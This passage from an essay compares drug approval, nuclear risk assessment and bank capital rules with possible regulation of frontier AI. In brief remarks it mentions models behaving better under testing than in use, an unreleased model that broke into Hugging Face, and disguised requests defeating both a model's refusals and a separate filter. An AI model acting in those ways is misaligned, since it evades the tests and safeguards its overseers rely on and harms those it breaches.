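A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, mainly to find out whether it is too toxic to give to people. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The 1938 arrangement therefore still applies at this early stage, when only a few volunteers are at risk.

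Human testing has three phases. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 100 healthy volunteers to look for toxic effects and a safe dose. In phase 2, they try it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or another treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs get through the first phase, a third of those get through the second, and 25% to 30% of those that remain get through the third. On those figures, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases.

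The company should agree its plan for the main trials with the FDA by the end of phase 2, so that it knows what result it needs before it sees the data. It then submits a huge file of results to FDA physicians, chemists and statisticians, who usually aim to review it within ten months, or six for urgent drugs. They may ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the file in public and vote. The vote does not bind the agency, which approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 against its advisers' advice. If the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the label, which gives the uses, doses and warnings.

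Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (the limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients). The drug could still cause hundreds of cases among a million users. So the FDA collects reports of harm after a drug goes on sale, and can change the label, demand further studies or remove the drug.

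The studies that companies promise to do after approval are the weakest part of the system. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of 85 studies that companies had promised when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, they had completed 26.

In drug approval, different parties make the four decisions in a safety standard. Congress requires drugs to be safe but has set no numerical limit on harm. Since every drug has side effects, the FDA decides how much risk is tolerable by weighing it against the benefit for the use on the label. A side effect that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug. Congress outlines the required tests and the FDA sets the details, though each company proposes its own trial design. The company pays for the trials and runs them, usually through hospitals and contractors. The FDA can reanalyse the data and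 inspects the work, which matters because some testing laboratories have committed fraud. If a drug fails, the law bars the company from selling it.

Drug companies and AI developers both run most of their own tests, but a drug company does not set the standard its drug must meet and cannot decide that the drug has met it.

### Why two trials, and why the FDA now usually wants one

For decades the FDA read the plural "investigations" in the 1962 law as a demand for at least two convincing trials. The reason is partly arithmetic. Some patients recover whatever they take, so a useless drug can look good by luck. By convention a trial succeeds only if a useless drug would do that well at most 2.5% of the time, or once in 40 trials. A useless drug that faces two independent trials has to be lucky twice:

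0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

This is the chance that a useless drug passes. The share of passing drugs that are useless also depends on how many useless drugs companies test. Suppose they test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, 90 working drugs pass along with about 23 useless ones, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. With two trials, 81 working drugs pass and probably no useless ones (the expected number is 0.6). The second trial screens out nearly all the remaining useless drugs but also rejects nine working ones. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, a single trial would pass 450 of them and about 13 useless ones, so fewer than 3% of the drugs that passed would be useless.

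The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If both share a flaw, such as patients guessing from side effects that they are taking the real drug, that flaw can produce two false successes. For this reason, the FDA's 2019 guidance says that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones. It adds that a second trial protects against fraud or a peculiarity at one site, which a stricter statistical threshold in a single trial does not.

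Congress loosened the requirement in 1997 by allowing the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results in a related disease. Many drugs have since reached the market that way, according to BioPharma Dive. In September 2025 the FDA set out a one-trial route for certain very rare genetic diseases, generally those with fewer than 1,000 American patients. In February 2026 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for new drugs in general.

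Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argue that requiring two trials made sense when companies tested substances they barely understood. Researchers can now often show how a drug acts in the body, and a main trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They add that two badly designed trials prove less than one good one. In the calculation above, their argument means that companies now start with better candidates. The argument has some merit, but most drugs that enter human trials still fail, so understanding the biology does not yet reliably predict whether a drug works.

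The FDA's revised draft guidance from June, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is more careful than the announcement. It generally expects either strong confirmatory evidence from related trials or a single highly persuasive trial. That single trial should measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible illness, and give consistent results across different groups. The draft also acknowledges that when there was little reason to expect a drug to work, one trial at the usual 2.5% level may let through too many false positives. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), interprets the draft as making the old exception the default.

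Critics disagree about how much will change. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, says the announcement may matter much less than it seems and notes that Prasad and Makary cited no evidence for the surge in drug development they predicted. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials objected to the process, and BioSpace's *It’s Official* reports that the policy pushed out at least one high-ranking official.

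A public regulator can therefore loosen its own test, much as Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened theirs. Unlike those companies, the FDA had to stay within a law it cannot rewrite and asked for public comments on the draft. The agency can easily reverse the change, since guidance does not bind it. Prasad has since left his post, and Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reported on 1 December that the agency was again under temporary leadership.

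### Does approval power create knowledge?

Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the research group AI Now, which Kapczynski advised, builds on this argument. On this view, the FDA keeps bad drugs off the market and also makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise have no reason to pay for, which has supported a whole field of expertise. Testing a drug already on sale can lose a company a profitable product, but when approval is required first, the company has to test the drug before it can sell it.

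The history supports this claim well. Companies sold the 1,051 failed drugs for years without showing that they worked, and did the missing research, if at all, only when the FDA threatened to withdraw the drugs. The record on studies due after approval, where companies completed 26 of 85, is stronger evidence. The same companies had finished expensive trials to win approval, but were slow to finish these later studies because sales no longer depended on them.

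But the FDA did not invent the methods it demanded. Carpenter and Ezell stress that its standards grew alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics, and that cancer researchers did much to develop phased trials. If Congress had required controlled trials in 1906, few people would have known how to run one. Approval power seems very good at making companies use a known method, but there is less evidence that it can produce a new one. This is a serious limit for AI, because researchers still disagree about how to measure many of the gravest risks.

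### Drugs that came late or never

The main objection to approval power is that it also delays good drugs and prevents others from being developed. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated this effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced just over 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to estimate how many would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. His estimate was close to the earlier average, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

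The fall in new drugs would have been welcome if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that sales of useless drugs should fade as doctors stop prescribing them. Sales of drugs introduced before 1962 held up about as well as sales of later ones, so he concluded that few of the earlier drugs had been useless. He estimated that the amendments' net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

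The argument is weak because it relies on doctors' habits, and steady sales are poor evidence that a drug works. The National Academy's review led the FDA to reject almost a third of the older drugs, many of which doctors were still prescribing. Some of the rejected drugs may have worked even though no one had proved it. The number of new drugs had also been falling since about 1959, before the law changed.

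Later researchers used Britain as a comparison, since a worldwide shortage of good ideas would have affected both countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The difference suggests that American regulation did reduce the number of new drugs per dollar, but by about half as much as the raw decline implies. The physician William Wardell found that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in America, and he called the delay the "drug lag". Britain also began reviewing new drugs after thalidomide, so these studies compare strict regulation with lighter regulation rather than with none.

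The FDA has since cut much of the delay in review. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to meet deadlines. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA took a median of 322 days to review a new drug, compared with 366 for its European counterpart. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of their data.

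Requiring proof before sale leaves open how strict the test should be. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the false-positive rate that would do patients the least total harm, counting both ineffective drugs approved and effective drugs rejected. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had few treatments, the rate was 24% to 28%, about ten times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%. The 2.5% convention therefore includes a judgment about which mistake is worse, even though it looks purely technical.

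Peltzman and the later researchers show that slow approval does serious harm. Their findings give less reason to abandon approval, since the FDA recovered much of the lost time by hiring reviewers and kept its veto. Their estimates also concern products that mainly affect the person who takes them. If a product could kill many people who never used it, a wrong approval would do far more harm, while the harm from delay would stay the same.

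### An "FDA for AI"

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" before chatbots were popular. The idea spread in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like regime for AI. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warned that such licensing would lead to technological stagnation, extending Peltzman's objection about drugs to software.

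Carpenter and Ezell examine whether drug-style approval would work for frontier models. Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a long history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, in which the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The veto makes companies test more than they would choose to, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. A company that expects to seek approval for future products also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Both incentives should apply to AI companies, which release new models every few months.

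The system also depends on several conditions that the drug industry largely meets:

- The regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it.
- Scientists know most of the things that can go wrong, and can estimate how often they happen.
- Outsiders can tell whether a company has run the required tests.
- It is hard to develop or sell the product in secret.

Frontier AI best meets the condition that regulators can identify the companies they regulate. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a few firms can do it, and it needs so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training methods could change this. They also worry that developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Drug regulation offers some reassurance, because Europe long had laxer standards than the United States but later tightened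 them.

Identifying the product is harder for AI than for drugs. A molecule is the same in every pill, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. A developer can keep training a model after approval, and customers can connect it to new tools or, if they have a copy, retrain it themselves. Any of these changes may alter what the model can do. Requiring a new approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator, but if it required none, it would soon be supervising a model it had never tested.

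The FDA can accept a risk of liver damage because it knows who will take a drug, how much, and what for. A regulator of general-purpose models would have no single benefit to weigh against the risk. Doctors have also studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and can measure it in a trial, whereas there is no large sample of AI catastrophes to study. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better when it is being tested than when people use it.

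AI Now concludes from this that FDA-style approval best suits particular applications, where somebody can say what the product is for and measure whether it works. The FDA already does this for medical devices that contain AI. For the general-purpose models underneath, AI Now thinks financial regulation may be a better guide. Approval by application seems right for a diagnostic tool or a hiring system, but it leaves out the dangers that the companies' own frameworks mostly cover, such as biological weapons, which are not tied to any one application.

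Drug approval is also a check before sale, but an AI model can do harm before anyone sells it. A failed drug usually sits safely on a shelf, whereas an unreleased model can be stolen or cause damage during testing. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was unreleased, so a veto over its release would have come too late. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, before a large training run or even before a company operates a large data centre. The regulator would then have to judge a model that does not exist yet, with much less evidence than the FDA has when it reviews a drug. Such a review would be closer to the FDA's check before human trials, which assesses whether the experiment is safe enough to start.

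Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, but could develop. An earlier paper, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), suggests that governments could try parts of the system without committing to all of it. Drug law also developed piece by piece, starting with the act of 1906, which punished false labels. California's SB 53 mainly punishes companies for breaking their own published promises, so it is closer to that act than to the amendments of 1962.

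Repeating that history with AI would be a problem because Congress acted in 1938 and 1962 only after people had been hurt. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape, and that this may be a reason to start with stricter rules. A regulator trying to prevent a first catastrophe cannot measure the harm in a trial, so it has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

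## Nuclear power: estimating rare accidents and choosing an acceptable risk

When utilities began planning power reactors in the 1950s, American nuclear regulators had to estimate the chance of a disaster with almost no accidents to learn from. They took three decades to state an acceptable risk as a number.

### A regulator that was also a promoter

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the weapons programme, now had to both encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. Congress asked for "adequate protection" of health and safety and left the agency to decide what that meant.

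The AEC took advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts who reviewed each application. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes a case in which the advice was unwelcome. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that can produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The committee concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

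While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The agency refused to give the governor of Michigan the committee's report. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one and added the word "conditional" to the permit, because the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the plant. This requirement was a real safeguard, but refusing a licence is much harder once a company has paid to build the plant.

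Congress reacted in 1957 by writing the committee into law, making its reports on licence applications public and requiring a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three changes. It accepted them because they came attached to a bill it badly wanted, which provided government insurance for reactor owners. (Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel did melt in 1966, though very little radiation escaped.)

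### A worst case without a probability

To help Congress with the insurance bill, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated how bad an accident could be. Its 1957 study, known as WASH-740, covered a scenario in which a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building around the reactor failed. Brookhaven estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). The AEC polled experts, put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

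Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The government added $500 million, a sum that Senator Clinton Anderson chose rather arbitrarily. The combined $560 million was 8% of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

Brookhaven updated the study in the mid-1960s and, because reactors had grown, raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC hired a contractor to calculate the probability of a major accident, hoping that a low figure would put the death toll in context. The contractor had only a short operating record to work from, and could show only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgment, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion.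 The regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

### The emergency cooling hearings

For years the AEC could regulate reactors without estimating the probability of accidents because it trusted the containment building to hold whatever happened inside. In 1966 its advisers recognised that the core of a large new reactor might melt through the steel vessel and then through the building's concrete floor. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks.

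Engineers had little experience of how such a system would work in a real accident. In late 1970 and early 1971, a team at the AEC's test site in Idaho tested one on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a power reactor's core. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of the water ran out through the break that had caused the leak.

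The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove the systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and hurried out interim rules in June 1971. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, attacked the rules as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. The agency then held hearings, starting in early 1972. They took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one.

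The hearings followed the courtroom-style procedure that Weinberg favoured and Jasanoff distrusted, and they partly support both views. They exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts that the agency had preferred to keep private. But they also further damaged the agency's reputation, and cross-examination could not replace a full-scale test.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. A new energy agency took over research and promotion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975. The NRC describes safety as the only mission it was given. But the AEC had also had too few staff for its workload, besides having to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Walker and Wellock report that its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. A regulator with a single mission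 would have struggled with that increase too.

### Building a probability out of parts

If no reactor of a certain type has melted down, engineers cannot observe how often that type melts down. They can estimate the rate with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the observed failure rates of the reactor's parts, such as how often its pumps fail to start. The example below uses invented numbers.

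1. Choose an event that could start an accident and estimate its frequency. Suppose a small pipe breaks once in 100 years of operation.
2. List the safety systems that must respond, in order. Each can work or fail, so the possibilities branch into an event tree.
3. Estimate how often each system fails by drawing a fault tree, which traces the failure back to combinations of broken parts. Suppose the cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts.
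4. Multiply the numbers along each branch.
5. Add up the branches that end in the same way, then do the same for every other starting event.

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core intact | About 1 in 100 |
| Fails (1 in 10,000) | Holds (9 in 10) | Core melts, little escapes | 9 in 10 million |
| Fails (1 in 10,000) | Fails (1 in 10) | Core melts, large release | 1 in 10 million |

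The core melts in the last two branches, so the total is one in a million per year.

Now suppose that both pumps take their power from one cable, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. The cooling system then fails about 11 times in 10,000, and the chance of a melted core rises elevenfold, to 11 in a million. A third pump on the same cable would hardly help. Engineers call a shared fault like this a common-cause failure, and an analyst who overlooks one can greatly underestimate the risk.

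In the late 1960s, reactor makers and regulators fought over how often a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency. General Electric estimated less than once in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain thought it was between one in 100 and one in 10,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the safeguards committee, pointed out that a single cause, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, could disable several components at once. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

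In a full assessment, analysts also estimate how much radioactive material would escape after the core melts, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would harm. They should give a range for every number, since many of the inputs are guesses.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to carry out the first such assessment of nuclear power plants. Some staff wanted a better tool for regulation, while the agency's general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. Wellock recounts that the commissioners fully approved the study in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a core-melt accident with serious health effects at one in a million. Rasmussen's team had done little of the fault-tree work by then.

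The Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, involved nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. Its August 1974 draft estimated the frequency of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, almost 60 times what the AEC had expected. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would average one core melt every 17 years instead of one every 1,000 years. The study also found that small leaks, human mistakes and common-cause failures contributed more to the danger than the large pipe rupture that had been central to the cooling hearings.

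The study was more reassuring about consequences, and the executive summary emphasized this. According to the summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to cause an accident killing 1,000 people as a meteorite was to kill that many. Critics objected that the summary compared Rasmussen's very uncertain estimates with well-measured risks, such as plane crashes.

The NRC published the final version in 1975 and later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In September 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But it also concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

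Two months later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation got out. Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as a leading danger. Regulators went back to the study, and the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

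Three Mile Island showed that Rasmussen's team was right about which kinds of accident to look for, but it gave less support to their estimate of the total risk. American power reactors had run for well under 1,000 reactor-years by then. If the chance of a core melt was one in 17,000 per reactor-year, the chance of one happening that early was below 6%. Either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low, and one accident isn't enough to tell which, so Lewis's group was right about the uncertainty.

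### Who chose 0.1%

A presidential commission investigated the accident and urged the NRC to explain more clearly what level of safety it was aiming for. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes how it did this. The safeguards committee produced the first trial set of numbers in 1980. It compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. A large reactor generates somewhat less electricity than that in a year. The committee proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.

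The committee also wanted to count large accidents more heavily than small ones by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, a choice that scientists could inform but not derive. An accident that killed 1,000 people at once would then count as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents.

Industry made its own proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, suggested that a plant should add no more than one in 100,000 to the most exposed neighbour's yearly risk of death. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute would have accepted an upper limit ten times as high, with a much stricter target for designers. The forum and the safeguards committee both proposed a goal of limiting the chance of a core melt to one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

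The NRC held two workshops in 1981 for people from industry, public interest groups, universities and elsewhere. It published a draft for comment in February 1982, revised it in 1983, tested it for two years and adopted the final goals in August 1986. The public could comment on the figure, but the presidentially appointed commissioners decided it.

The two numerical limits apply to people who live near a plant:

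- An average person within a mile should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no higher than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- People within ten miles should face a risk of fatal cancer from the plant no higher than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

Around that time, accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000. The limits, at 0.1% of those rates, are about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year. The commissioners reasoned that a risk this small would give neighbours no special cause for concern, but they did not claim that anything above 0.1% would be significant.

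Some of the most important choices are easy to miss. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, so including distant people with little exposure hid the higher risk to those nearby. The final version cut the distance to ten miles. The safeguards committee pointed out that the cancer limit protects individuals rather than society, because it doesn't depend on how many people are exposed. A plant beside a city could cause far more expected deaths than a rural one while both met the goal. The final goals also set no limit on land contamination. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring its risk.

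The goals have never been a legal limit for a particular plant. Travers (2001) notes in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that they were not a regulation but influenced the guidelines for deciding when to order upgrades at existing plants. In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to a later NRC staff paper (1998). They also called a core-damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year a useful benchmark, but refused to turn such numbers into licensing requirements because the uncertainties were still too large.

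That benchmark sounds remote for one plant. A hundred reactors running for 40 years make 4,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one core-damage event is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>4,000</sup> ≈ 0.33, or 33%

If the containment fails in one of every ten such events, the chance of a large release over the same period is about 4%. The two limits cover only the risk to neighbours, so they do not determine whether chances of 33% and 4% are acceptable for the whole country.

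### The order to overhaul the NRC

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to overhaul the NRC. He complained that the agency guarded against remote risks without weighing the downsides of having fewer reactors, and that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order requires the agency to decide on a new reactor within 18 months and gives it until November 2026 to finish a wholesale revision of its rules.

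The complaint has some force. Peltzman made the same argument about drugs, and the safeguards committee's own figures for coal show why delay can kill. Reviews have already become faster. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, instead of the 27 months originally scheduled. It is not yet clear whether the faster review overlooked anything.

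The dispute over the NRC's independence is sharper. An earlier order, from February 2025, requires agencies such as the NRC to submit important rules to the White House for review. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. Critics, including the former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane, fear that a commission under this pressure will approve designs it has doubts about. Supporters reply that an elected president should be able to direct an agency that has held the nuclear industry back.

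Both sides have a point, because they are partly talking about different decisions. A president has a good claim to influence how much risk the country accepts in return for electricity, but winning an election is not evidence about how often a valve sticks. The order covers both kinds of decision. It directs the NRC to reconsider its assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small, a question Weinberg thought would take billions of mice to settle. It also cuts the safeguards committee to the legal minimum, which exists only because Congress wrote the committee into law after the Detroit affair.

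### A number for AI

No government has set a comparable number for AI. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) found that the rules in the European Union, China and the United States state neither an acceptable failure rate nor a way to check one. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies, and that the developer then run statistical tests to show that the system stays below it. Their model is aviation, where the limit for a critical function such as flight control is one failure in a billion hours.

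The first step gives the decision about tolerable risk to a public body, where it belongs. The second runs into the same limit as a drug trial that looks for rare side effects. If a system fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show a failure rate below one in a million, a developer needs about three million representative tests with no failures. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total. One in a million isn't very strict for a popular product, since a model that answered a billion questions a day at that rate would fail 1,000 times a day.

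Nuclear power could not pass such a test either. American power reactors have run for at least 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. By the same formula, that record shows only that the rate is below about one in 1,300 per reactor-year, a limit far higher than the one-in-10,000 benchmark. To estimate rates lower than the record can show, the NRC relies on event trees, fault trees and the failure records of parts.

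Three million automated tests may be affordable for an AI company, at least for failures that a computer can score, but the tests would probably not be independent. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 harmful requests and tests 1,000 rewordings of each. If all the rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run only 3,000 tests, and the bound is one in 1,000. Real rewordings fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying on 5% to 20% of harmful requests after trivial changes in wording. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so a trick that works on one will usually work on the rest, just as one bad cable can stop every pump it feeds.

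The formula also assumes that future use will resemble the tests, but models keep changing after release, and some users deliberately search for whatever the tests missed. Equipment failures at a nuclear plant don't involve this kind of deliberate search. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no way to measure it, but deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers in the AI companies' frameworks.

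Levy and Perl measure near misses to avoid running huge numbers of tests. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records how much confidence the system gives to its leading wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to those scores and calculates how often the system would choose a wrong answer. For small aviation networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. In a trial on a language model with random typing errors, they differed from the true values by up to 0.17 percentage points.

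That is accurate enough for many purposes, but 0.17 percentage points is 1,700 times as large as one in a million. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve often doesn't fit language models. When it doesn't, the formal guarantee fails. To cover a whole category of inputs, they add a margin of error calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, a general statistical bound. Shrinking that margin to one in a billion at their 99% confidence level would take about two billion billion inputs. The method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range. It may suit their worked example, an automatic braking camera, though they have not yet certified a real one, but it could not certify that a frontier model won't help to cause a catastrophe.

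The nuclear comparison may still be useful despite these obstacles. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development whereas governments led early nuclear work, and that people disagree more about the dangers of AI. Hatz replies that we can also learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The works on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic, and one proposes requiring developers to show that their risks stay below a limit set in advance.

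That proposal would require more than the NRC has required of reactor owners. Although the agency had decades of data on valves and pumps, it declined to make its overall risk figures a condition for a licence. An AI regulator could set a limit as a public goal, as the NRC did, and enforce more specific rules about safeguards that inspectors can check. It would have to say plainly that nobody can yet show whether a model meets the limit.

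The event tree may transfer to AI better than the number. For a biological attack, the branches would be whether someone tries, whether the model's safeguards fail, whether its help makes a difference and whether the attack succeeds. Testers can measure only some of these probabilities, so multiplying all four would give an estimate no more trustworthy than those of the 1960s. But suppose a developer relies on the model's own refusals and on a separate filter that checks its answers. If each fails once in 100 attempts, the developer might expect both to fail together once in 10,000. If a disguised request that defeats one usually defeats the other, the real figure is close to one in 100. The developer can find that out without knowing how many people will try.

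## Bank capital: letting firms measure their own risk

The NRC refused to make a plant's calculated risk a condition of its licence because the numbers were too uncertain. Since the late 1990s, bank regulators have instead let large banks estimate their risks with their own statistical models and have turned those estimates into binding capital requirements, even though the estimates were hardly easier to check.

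### What capital is for

A bank mostly lends out other people's money. Suppose it makes €100 million of loans, using €92 million from depositors and €8 million from its shareholders. The €8 million is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the shareholders lose their €8 million and the bank is €2 million short of what it owes depositors. That remaining loss falls on the depositors or, where the government insures deposits, on the insurance fund and perhaps on taxpayers.

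Banks usually want less capital than regulators do. A bank that makes a yearly profit of €1 million on €8 million of capital earns a 12.5% return. With €4 million of capital, the same profit would be a 25% return, but a loss of €5 million would ruin the bank. A capital requirement is a safety standard that sets how large a loss a bank must be able to survive.

### A club without legal power

In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had paid it in marks earlier that day and did not receive the dollars they were owed in New York. At the end of the year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. According to its own history, the committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. They are central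 banks and bank supervisors (the authorities that inspect banks), but the committee itself cannot pass laws or inspect or fine banks.

The Committee turned to capital in the early 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis began and the capital ratios of the big international banks were falling. A country that raised its requirements alone would have put its banks at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave much the same reason in 2026 for dropping its promise to act alone. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint standard, which put pressure on the others, and the whole Committee agreed on a standard in July 1988.

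The 1988 accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their "risk-weighted" assets by the end of 1992. A loan to a company counted in full, so €100 million of such loans required €8 million of capital. A home mortgage counted at 50%, a loan to a bank in a rich country at 20%, and a loan to a rich country's government at zero.

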